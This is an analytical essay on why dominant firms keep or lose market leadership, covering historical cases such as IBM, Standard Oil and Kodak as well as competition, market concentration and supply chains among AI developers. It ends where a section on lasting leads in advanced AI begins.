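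The fall of Italian fascism provided a better test, because it cut firms' political ties for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of individual firms. In 1941, 80 per cent of the 150 largest Italian firms had a politician as an officer or director, according to *Political Connections Cause Resource Misallocation* (Faccio and McConnell, 2023). After the regime collapsed in 1943, new laws barred leading fascists from office, and only one of the 949 members of the fascist chamber sat in the next legislature. The firms did not replace their old politicians with new ones.

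Faccio and McConnell report in *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* that the firms that lost their connections became substantially more likely to lose their dominant positions. The 2023 study measured profits rather than rank. It found that between 1944 and 1950, the return on equity (annual profit as a percentage of book equity) of previously connected firms fell by about 9 percentage points a year relative to other firms. The same comparison at the end of the First World War showed no such effect, so the end of a war does not by itself explain the fall.

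This is the strongest evidence in the record about why leaders last, but many of the politicians lost their seats on company boards as well as in parliament, so the firms may have suffered partly from losing experienced directors. Faccio and McConnell are also more cautious in the abstract of the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, where they write that connections "can play a role" in keeping large firms large.

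If they are right, some of the longest-lived market positions are poor evidence that economic advantage sustains itself. Protected firms depend on a government's power, and the Italian firms became vulnerable when that government fell. But size and political connections also reinforced each other. In the 1910 and 2000 samples, the effect of size on a firm's chance of staying at the top was more than twice as large for connected firms as for unconnected ones. A leader that can turn wealth into protection, and protection into more wealth, benefits from feedback that would not show up in sales figures alone.

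### Turnover since 2000

Economists use the displacement rate, the chance that a leading firm loses its position within a stated period, to test whether leaders are becoming safer now, which the studies of the past century can't show. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, measures how likely the four largest American firms in each industry by sales were to have dropped out of the top four after four years, and finds that this has become steadily less likely since 2000. Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* describes the measure as the chance of dropping out by the next year, and adds that it had risen during the 1990s. Turnover among the 100 largest firms also rose until 2000 and then fell sharply, according to Michel's summary of the research for SSTI, an American non-profit.

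The rate depends heavily on the length of the period. A constant risk of 5 per cent a year amounts to almost 19 per cent over four years. The measure also counts a slip from fourth place to fifth as displacement, but not a fall from first place to fourth. It is therefore a better guide to whether newcomers can join the leading group than to whether one firm controls a market.

To find the cause of the decline, Bessen and colleagues compared the top firms with those just below them. The gap between the two groups in acquisitions, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying had not changed when displacement began to fall, but the gap in spending on proprietary software, which firms develop for their own use, had grown enormously. Walmart and Amazon, for example, invested heavily in systems that manage stock and speed up deliveries. Such software has a high fixed cost, which favours larger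 firms, and rivals cannot buy it.

Bessen and colleagues conclude that these investments can account for most of the decline and that the relationship appears to be causal. The timing supports their conclusion but can't prove it alone, because a firm confident of keeping its lead has more reason to pay for software that takes years to earn back its cost. In the abstract of their working paper, they make the more modest claim that the investments are "distinctly associated with greater persistence".

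They also found that firms were more likely to lose their places in industries with higher markups, where prices are further above costs. High profits can attract challengers, so a very profitable leader isn't necessarily secure.

Research on innovation has found a similar slowdown. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compiled 105 studies of whether innovation has become less disruptive. The studies used evidence ranging from patents and scientific papers to music and firm displacement rates, and most found a decline, with some exceptions and rebounds. This makes the American result less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, though a decline in disruptive science is only distantly related to how secure leading firms are.

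Europe shows a weaker trend. In *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019. They measured how often leaders stayed in the leading group, whether they kept the same rank, and how much their market shares moved. They treated companies with the same owner as one firm and accounted for some markets being national and others international. Overall, leaders' positions remained about as open to challenge as before, with some signs that they had become less so.

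A companion paper, *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* (2025), found a clearer decline in turnover among European leaders, both within whole industries and narrower product markets. It also found that brands performed worse after an acquisition than brands that had not changed hands, which casts doubt on how far leaders can secure their position by buying rivals.

In Australia, Competition Tracker (2026) reports that the proportion of top-four firms still in the top four three years later rose for about a decade to a peak of 70 per cent, then fell to 61 per cent by 2021, about where it had started. The rise was undone within the COVID period, so a long decline in turnover can reverse quickly.

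Turnover among America's leading firms has slowed, but most leaders could still fall within a century. If the risk of displacement dropped from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent, the time it takes for half of leaders to lose their place would double, from less than 7 years to more than 13. Even then, fewer than one leader in a hundred would stay on top without a break for a century. For some leads to become permanent, the risk would have to keep falling towards zero, and the decline since 2000 has not lasted long enough to show whether it will.

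## Why dominant firms fall

Whether the risk of displacement could ever fall to zero depends on why leaders fall. A new technology can make a company's skills worthless. A company can also be slow to replace a product that still earns money, or be too large to manage well. Rivals can copy it, and a government can break it up. Some of these dangers exist only for companies, while others could affect anyone who holds an advantage.

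### A new technology

Kodak was far better than most companies at making photographic film, but it had no such advantage in digital sensors or electronics. It still became, for a time, the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 per cent of the market, according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). It went bankrupt anyway, because the digital camera market was worth much less than the film market had been. Margins on cameras were narrow, and people who bought a digital camera did not keep coming back for film. Its rival Fujifilm made some digital cameras, but it also used its skill with chemicals and thin films to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 Fujifilm was a $21 billion business, and cameras were about 5 per cent of it.

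*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) presents the best-known theory of how new technologies defeat leading firms. Clayton Christensen studied the hard disk drive industry because its product generations were short. In his account, good companies keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, until the products do more than most customers need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper that those customers don't want. The leaders could make it too, but they see little profit in it. By the time the newcomer's product is good enough for the main market, the leaders are too late.

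In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this account in "How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?", published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They asked roughly 80 industry experts whether each part of the theory fitted the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on the subject. They did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

| Part of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
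|---|---|
| Leaders were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products outran customers' needs | 17 |
| Leaders were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| Leaders lost substantial market share | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four parts were unrelated, about four or five cases would have all of them by chance. Finding seven is therefore weak evidence that the parts belong to a single process. The weakest part is the claim that products exceed customers' needs. One doctor, asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

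The test casts more doubt on Christensen's explanation than on the idea that new technologies bring down leading firms, since the leaders ended up in trouble in 48 of the 77 cases. Christensen chose the cases as examples of disruption, so we can't use them to estimate how often leaders fall in general. That choice also makes the 29 cases in which the leaders did not get into trouble more surprising.

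King and Baatartogtokh found other patterns that explained many of the cases. In at least 40 per cent of cases, economies of scale had grown. Borders, an American bookseller, had used large shops to undercut small ones. When books could be sold online from central warehouses, the company that sold the most online had the advantage, and Borders couldn't cover the fixed cost of its large shops once Amazon took some of its customers. Increasing returns can therefore destroy a leader as well as protect one, if they reward assets it doesn't have.

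In at least 30 per cent of the cases, newcomers outnumbered the leaders. Suppose 99 newcomers and one leader each try a different way of doing business online, and only one way works. Even if the leader is ten times as likely to find it as any single newcomer, it has only about a 9 per cent chance of finding it first.

A leader can sometimes let newcomers try out new technologies and then make a deal with one that succeeds. On the blog Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans describes his study with Matt Marx and David Hsu of nearly six decades of the speech recognition industry. Most technologies that start out worse than existing ones stay worse, so leaders have good reason to ignore them, while newcomers have less to lose by trying them. Once a newcomer has shown that its technology works, both sides may gain from cooperating. The study found that companies with disruptive technologies tended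 to compete with the leaders at first and cooperate with them later. In animation, Disney similarly worked with Pixar and eventually bought it. A leader can do this only if it finds the right newcomer in time and can offer it acceptable terms.

### The cost of replacing one's own product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new sales partly replace its old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and an invention would raise that to $120 million, a gain of only $20 million. If a newcomer patented the invention instead, the two would compete, and the newcomer might earn $50 million and the old monopolist $40 million.

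Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist should also consider what happens if somebody else gets the patent. If the newcomer is certain to get it unless the monopolist does, the monopolist chooses between earning $120 million and $40 million a year. The patent is worth $80 million a year to the monopolist and $50 million to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outbid the newcomer. The same is true whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms would earn between them. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) explain that a monopolist can even profit by patenting a technology and shelving it just to keep others out.

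Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the conclusion can reverse when nobody knows whose research will succeed. In her model, the monopolist spends less on research than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. To see why, using the same figures, suppose each side thinks the other has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that if both succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. Success is then worth about $48 million a year to the challenger but only about $22 million to the monopolist, because the challenger would usually have failed anyway and the monopolist would only be replacing its own product. In this example, the monopolist has more to gain than the challenger only if each side thinks the other's chance of success is above two-thirds. A monopolist that feels secure may therefore neglect an invention it would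 pursue if it expected a rival to succeed.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection. If inventors can sell their patents, the more efficient researcher will always win the race, but the monopoly could still survive because the monopolist could buy the patent. In the example, the newcomer would sell for anything above $50 million a year and the monopolist would pay up to $80 million, so both would gain from a sale if competition law allowed it.

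Theory alone can't determine which motive is stronger. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured them in the disk drive industry, which Christensen had studied. Drives came in successive sizes, from 14 inches across down to 2.5. Only about half of existing makers ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. Igami modeled the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, with each firm weighing the sales it would lose, the cost of the new technology and what its rivals would do. He then removed one consideration at a time. The table gives results from his 2013 draft. The gap is how far the share of existing makers that had adopted the new drives trailed the share of newcomers that had, averaged over several years.

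| Version of the model | Gap in adoption, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives included | 10 |
| Existing makers ignore the loss of their old sales | 5 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals | 16 |
| Existing makers have no cost advantage | 52 |

Fear of losing old sales slowed existing makers down, as Arrow predicted. The wish to get ahead of rivals sped them up, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted, but not by enough to close the gap with new entrants. The published version attributes at least 57 per cent of that gap to the loss of old sales.

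The model also shows how a delay can become permanent. The chance that an existing maker would adopt the new drives in a given year rose to 37 per cent in 1988, just before demand took off, then dropped to about 1 per cent. By then a dozen firms were making the new drives, and joining them was no longer worth the cost. These existing makers were not monopolists and always faced a threat from rivals, in an industry that had 178 firms over 23 years. A firm with no visible challenger would have less reason to hurry.

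### The difficulty of running a large organisation

The head of a large company depends on other people to supply information and carry out decisions. Suppose that each manager supervises ten people and that each handover loses a tenth of the message. In a company with 10,000 front-line workers, an instruction from the top passes through four handovers, and about 66 per cent of it survives. With a million workers, it passes through six, and about 53 per cent survives. On these assumptions, a company can grow a hundredfold and lose only another 13 per cent of the original message, so economies of scale could easily outweigh the loss.

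Employees may also want different things from the owners, which economists call an agency problem. A division head may hide bad news to protect a budget, and a chief executive near retirement may leave a costly problem for a successor. Managers at American steel companies did this while trade laws protected them from foreign competition. They agreed to labour contracts with expensive pensions and health care, which the companies could not afford once the protection ended. At Bethlehem Steel, a shrinking workforce had to earn enough to support a growing number of retired workers and their families. King and Baatartogtokh argue that such legacy costs had badly weakened several companies before newcomers supposedly disrupted them.

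Experience can also mislead an organisation. The American meat companies Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef partly because they had earlier failed to sell frozen beef. An industry historian told King and Baatartogtokh that the companies later realised how badly they had misjudged it.

Igami's estimates provide a rare test of whether such problems slow innovation. If bureaucracy made new technology more expensive for existing firms, they should have had higher costs than newcomers. In the 2013 draft, their cost of adopting the new drives was less than half the newcomers'. But the newcomers' figure included the cost of entering the industry, which Igami thought probably accounted for most of it. On his preferred reading, newcomers paid less than a third as much as existing firms for the innovation itself. The test shows that experience and existing facilities outweighed any organisational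 problems, but it doesn't show that those problems were small.

### Copying by rivals

When a company leads because of what it knows, its lead depends on how long rivals take to learn the same things. If the leader improves its product by 10 per cent a year and rivals can copy each version after two years, its product stays 21 per cent better than theirs. If copying takes five years, its product stays 61 per cent better. This relative advantage doesn't grow as the leader learns more, provided the pace of improvement and the copying delay stay the same. It shrinks if copying gets faster or improvement slows.

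Economists have asked whether a slower spread of technology from leading firms to others explains why American markets have become more concentrated. Among public companies, the largest firm's average share of its industry's sales rose from around 40 per cent in the 1990s to over 50 per cent in 2017, according to Olmstead-Rumsey's *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (2022). She describes Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates as arguing that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to the firms behind them, either because production depends more on data and information technology or because leaders use patents to block competitors. Bessen and colleagues linked proprietary software to falling displacement rates, which would fit this explanation.

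Olmstead-Rumsey proposes a different explanation, that the firms trailing the leaders have become worse at inventing. Kogan and colleagues had estimated each patent's value from how the company's share price moved when the patent was approved. Olmstead-Rumsey used these estimates to calculate the percentage each new patent added to the value of the company's existing patents. Smaller firms' patents used to add far more than leaders' patents did, but the advantage shrank sharply after 2000. The measure favours smaller firms, because a patent worth $1 million adds 10 per cent to a collection worth $10 million and only 1 per cent to one worth $100 million. That could explain why they scored higher, but it doesn't obviously explain the timing of the decline.

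In Olmstead-Rumsey's model, firms that are less likely to overtake the leader spend less on research. The leader, with less to fear, spends slightly more, and the gap widens. This mechanism accounts for the whole rise in concentration between the 1990s and the 2000s, but in her 2020 version it accounted for only about 40 per cent, so the result is sensitive to the details of the data and the model. In both versions, leaders stay ahead longer than they used to but still eventually lose the lead.

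The two explanations have different consequences for a leader, because a rival can catch up by copying, which reduces the leader's profits and market share, but needs some further advantage to move ahead. If Olmstead-Rumsey is right, a leader could be safer than before even if everything it did were easy to copy. Leaders can copy too. King and Baatartogtokh describe a start-up that designed a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped the large companies would ignore it. One of them noticed, brought out a better version and drove the start-up out of the market.

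### Intervention by the state

American governments have used competition law against several dominant companies, with very different results. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil at its height. Its share had fallen well below that by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up, because new oilfields had brought in competitors. The break-up produced 34 companies and ended Standard Oil's control of the industry, but its owners kept their wealth because they received shares in all 34. Two of the largest successors later merged to form ExxonMobil.

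The break-up of AT&T in 1984 dealt more directly with the source of the company's power. Rival long-distance companies needed AT&T's local networks to reach their customers. The settlement moved these networks into separate companies, which had to connect AT&T's rivals on equal terms. AT&T could then no longer use its control of the local networks to keep rivals out. The industry later became concentrated again, and in 2005 one of the separated local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

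A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000. An appeals court overturned the order in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. The eventual settlement left Microsoft intact but restricted how it dealt with computer makers and required it to share technical information with other software companies. Windows remained the leading system on personal computers, but Microsoft failed to repeat its success on smartphones. It is hard to say how much the case contributed to this. According to Gilbert (2021), the plaintiffs also claimed that Microsoft had harmed innovation, but the court did not address the claim.

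The recent cases against internet platforms have so far changed less than those against Standard Oil and AT&T. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. Meta, which owns Facebook, won its case in November 2025, when a judge found that the government had not proved Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. By the end of 2025, no court had ordered the break-up of any of these platforms.

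These cases also took a long time. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, AT&T in 1974 and Google in 2020, and the break-up or the order on remedies came about four and a half to nine years later. A firm that turned a lead into dominance within two or three years could do so before a court ruled. If a court waits for new competitors to weaken a monopoly, its ruling adds little to the effect of that competition.

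### The case of IBM

In the 1960s and 1970s IBM sold most of the world's mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used to keep records. Copying was already a threat. Gene Amdahl, who had helped design IBM's mainframes, left in 1970 and founded a company that sold machines able to run IBM's software. The US government also sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the market, but dropped the case in 1982.

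A new technology, the microprocessor, then made small computers cheap enough for individuals to own. IBM responded to it, although Christensen's theory might suggest that it would not. To avoid its own slow procedures, IBM assigned a small team in Florida to develop the IBM Personal Computer, which came out in 1981. The team saved time by buying the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to other companies. As King and Baatartogtokh note, IBM's reputation persuaded buyers that the system would become the standard, and that expectation helped it become one.

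IBM's attempt to escape the problems of a large organisation made its personal computer easier to copy. The standard belonged largely to IBM's suppliers, and by 1983 Compaq was selling a computer that ran the same software. Many other companies followed. When IBM introduced a new design in 1987 that was harder to copy, most of the industry stayed with the old one. According to Igami's 2013 draft, IBM sold 12.3 per cent of personal computers worldwide in 1986, when it was the largest seller, and 8.6 per cent in 1996, when Compaq had overtaken it.

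IBM lost control of the personal computer market, even though its design had won. In mainframes, it still has customers such as banks, but most computing moved to other machines. In a podcast by the investment firm a16z, Brian Arthur describes this as usual for companies with increasing returns, which dominate one niche until the next set of technologies brings in new players. Despite its strong position in mainframes, IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. It survived by appointing a chief executive from outside and selling more services, and sold its personal computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

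The replacement effect is harder to find in IBM's history. Cheap computers threatened sales of IBM's expensive ones, and in 1986 Compaq became the first to use Intel's faster 386 processor. IBM may have held back to protect its larger machines, or it may simply have been slow, and the order of events doesn't show which.

### Causes that need a company and causes that don't

The table separates what each cause owes to companies, their staff and the law from what could affect anyone with an advantage to defend.

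| Cause | What applies to companies | What could affect any holder |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Pension promises, contracts and shareholders who expect profits | Skills and equipment that suit only the old technology; being outnumbered by those searching for a new one |
| The replacement effect | Lost sales of an existing product | Anything the holder gains from present arrangements and would lose by changing them |
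| Organisational problems | Careers, retirement and pay | Loss of information, and differing aims, wherever the holder acts through others |
| Copying | Staff who leave, patents that expire and parts that anyone can buy | Rivals who can observe, steal or work out how the advantage works |
| State intervention | Courts that can fine the company or divide it | None, if the holder is stronger than the state |

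State intervention is the cause most specific to companies, because it requires an authority that the leader can't defeat or control. Some companies do weaken that authority, as the politically connected firms in Faccio and McConnell's study did. Several of the other causes also depend on the law. Compaq could sell its copies because the courts would protect its property from IBM, and a newcomer can turn down a leader's offer only if the leader can't take its technology by force.

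The replacement effect brings down a company because someone else is free to introduce the product the company neglects. But a holder of power that could stop others from doing so might improve very slowly and still stay in control.

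## What competition between AI developers shows so far

No AI developer can stop its rivals from releasing a better model, so a lead in AI has to survive open competition. Some economists expected such a lead to last. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply all customers more cheaply than several could. (A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that a developer trains on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many uses.) They were arguing partly against a senior engineer at Google, who had claimed in a leaked memo of May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had any significant barrier to keep rivals out.

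### The case for a natural monopoly

The case for increasing returns in AI starts with the fixed cost of training. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, while answering one more question costs very little. Suppose a model lasts a year and costs $1 billion to train, plus $10 per customer to run. One firm with 100 million customers would spend an average of $20 per customer. If two firms each trained a model and split the customers, the average would rise to $30. A single model can also do tasks as different as planning holidays and finding errors in computer code, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many markets. Newcomers also have to find chips, data and researchers when the leaders have already secured many of them.

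Customers' conversations give a developer more data to train on, but Vipra and Korinek thought this effect minor compared with the economies of scale. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which user data tip the market towards one firm only if developers learn from new data fast enough to outweigh the rate at which old data lose their value. For example, if a developer collects 100 units of data a year and half its stock goes out of date each year, the stock never grows beyond 200 units. A newcomer with as many users would have 94 per cent of that maximum after four years. In this case, an early start gives a developer little protection unless it also helps the developer keep attracting more users than its rivals.

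In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) add what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, and so build its next model sooner. Its lead could keep growing as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. This is the part of their argument closest to using power to gain more power, because the developer uses its current advantage directly to produce the next one.

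### Changes at the top

The market soon looked less like a monopoly. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where users choose the better of two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model ranked first, but it had only a 55 per cent chance of beating the second-ranked model on a given request, and a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth. The third-ranked model came from xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only 17 months before the model's release.

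Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since then, by Epoch's count from the summer of 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

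The count exaggerates how often one company overtook another, because a developer can replace its own model at the top. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) that set new records on the index. OpenAI's o1-mini set the record among these models in September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 broke it in December. OpenAI had held the record for more than six months, about twice as long as o1 alone, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later.

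Some of the leads were also too small to measure reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 2 points more than o1, and their ranges of plausible scores overlap. Developers also release models more often than they used to. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, sometimes just after a rival had overtaken it. More frequent releases shorten each model's time in the lead even if the gaps between the companies' models have not narrowed.

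Still, a strong intelligence feedback loop should have made leads longer, and no model since GPT-4 has led for a year. The index doesn't rule out the loop, because a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Rivals might then match its public models while falling further behind its unreleased ones.

### The distance to the followers

The time followers need to catch up is a better measure of a lead than how often the lead changes hands. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, or 8 points on the capabilities index. The index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take about seven months. Four months may therefore understate the gap, unless the leaders have recently been improving faster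 than usual.

Other comparisons suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But it warns that the private tests could exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

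Followers have stayed close to the leading AI developers with far less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 trails the leaders by only six to seven months in cybersecurity. Followers may save money by training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, or by hiring people with the right experience.

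A developer that depends on a stronger model's answers can catch up without being able to overtake. This would fit the pattern between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. So the lead has changed hands often, but within a small group of well-funded American companies.

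### Customers and revenue

A company can keep most of its customers after it no longer has the best model. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT accounted for 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, for another 30 per cent, and Google for 7 per cent. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue a year later, although several competitors had almost caught up technically. They attribute this lead to OpenAI's early start, and note that habit can make users much harder for a rival to win over.

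Anthropic's growth since then shows that a newcomer can win paying customers on a large scale. In 2023 it was too small to appear separately in those figures. By August 2026 its annual recurring revenue was more than $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Annual recurring revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it is not an audited record of what a company earned. Companies also calculate it differently, and one may count everything that customers pay through a cloud company while another counts only its own share.

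The number of developers that can survive depends on training costs as well as sales. Suppose customers together pay developers $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying among the leaders costs each developer $1 billion a year. Ten developers can then break even. If the surplus doubles to $20 billion but the cost of staying among the leaders rises to $5 billion, only four can break even.

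Korinek and Vipra were unsure in 2024 whether costs or sales would grow faster. Spending on computing power to train leading models had been roughly tripling every year, a thirtyfold increase in three years. The whole generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic's revenue alone is now more than twenty times that. With other developers included, sales have probably kept up with the trend in training costs, which would explain why the market still supports several leading companies. The comparison is rough because it compares a year's estimated spending with a projection from recent sales.

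Using several competing models at once, or multihoming, is cheap for some customers and expensive for others. In late 2024 OpenAI charged software companies about $10 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that GPT-4o produced. At that price, a company that needs ten million tokens a month pays $100 whether it buys them from one developer or from five that charge the same. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month for a chatbot must pay another $20 for a second, even to use it once. Korinek and Vipra suggest that services offering several developers' models for one fee, and common standards for connecting software to models, would make switching easier.

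OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, gives some idea of what happens when switching is easy. In July 2026 its largest provider had 19 per cent of usage and every other provider had less than 16 per cent, according to Akimitsu's working paper on the industry's supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity and American developers for 33 per cent. But people come to OpenRouter to choose among models, so its figures tend to understate loyalty to one developer. They also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

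Shares of usage can also differ greatly from shares of revenue. If American models cost ten times as much per token as the Chinese ones, their 33 per cent of usage would bring in about 83 per cent of revenue. A price difference that large is plausible, since Epoch described the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

### The view that models are a commodity

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI models have become commodities, meaning that buyers regard them as the same whoever makes them and choose the cheapest. He argues that spending more on training no longer protects a developer. Most training data come from the public internet, and Chinese developers have published methods that make training much cheaper. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computing power in the first and largest stage of training than GPT-4.5 did, because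 OpenAI got better results from additional training afterwards. Grogan expects the profits to go to companies that build products on top of the models. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that the market is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's advantage over the rest really has fallen from 26 per cent to 6 per cent.

Grogan overstates how close the open models are to the frontier. He says they have reached it, but Epoch measured lags. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train and matched o1. But published training costs usually cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

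Anthropic's revenue is evidence against the commodity view, because many customers pay for its models when they could download others for free. They evidently value the few months' lead over free models, or the service that comes with paid ones. But high revenue doesn't mean high profit. In 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, as one would expect if competitors were selling almost the same thing.

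Prices that low could still lead to a monopoly. A developer that earns only enough to run its models can't recover the cost of training them, and investors won't cover the losses forever. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet platforms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before most gave up and the survivors began to make large profits. Some smaller AI developers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. The present competition is therefore weak evidence about how many leading developers there will be in ten years.

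### Beneath the models

Developers depend on cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and on the firms that make the chips. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated each of these markets is. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

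| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

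Akimitsu does not have complete figures for AI chips themselves, but Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of them, which alone implies a score of at least 7,400. Large customers can avoid some of this dependence by designing their own chips. Google has done so, and its chips are the main reason it controls more AI computing power than anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But advanced AI chips of any design need packaging, nearly all of which is done by TSMC, and the most advanced ones need ASML's machines.

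A supplier's power over developers depends on what they would lose without its product. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent to that cost, but without gallium nobody could make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the supply. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. An American court can't break up a Chinese state monopoly, so governments have responded with export controls and subsidies for their own industries. Producers extract gallium from common aluminium ores, so other countries could build plants to do the same.

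Concentration among cloud providers could also reduce competition between AI developers. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider, while developing competing models of its own. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power. A cloud company in this position could favour one developer over another. But it earns money whichever developer wins, which gives it a reason to keep several in business.

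### Which markets could tip

The models themselves meet few of the conditions under which network effects tip a market to one firm. ChatGPT's users gain little directly from one another, and many business customers can divide their work among developers at no extra cost. Economies of scale favour a small number of developers, but the market has so far grown fast enough to support several. The intelligence feedback loop could still let one developer dominate without any network effect, which is the main reason the current rivalry can't show whether one eventually will.

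In cloud computing, economies of scale have produced three large firms, none of which has taken the whole market. AI chips fit the conditions for tipping better. Programmers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because so many people own Nvidia's chips, and customers then buy the chips because the software exists. This is an indirect network effect, but a large enough company can escape it, as Google has with its own chips. ASML and TSMC owe their positions more to research costs and long experience than to network effects, so their markets are closer to the natural monopoly that Vipra and Korinek predicted for the models. A high score on the index does not prove that feedback caused the concentration or that the concentration will last.

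The competitors in all these markets are companies, not AI systems, and the systems do not share in their developers' gains. When o1 replaced o1-mini at the top of Epoch's list, OpenAI kept its lead, but o1-mini gained nothing from having been first. OpenAI can spend the revenue from one model on the next because it owns the revenue, the computers and the model.

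## Models of a lasting lead in advanced AI

AI developers are now months apart. If AI made technology advance ten or a hundred times faster than today, those few months could bring decades' worth of inventions. Several researchers have studied whether a company or country could turn such a lead into lasting dominance.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

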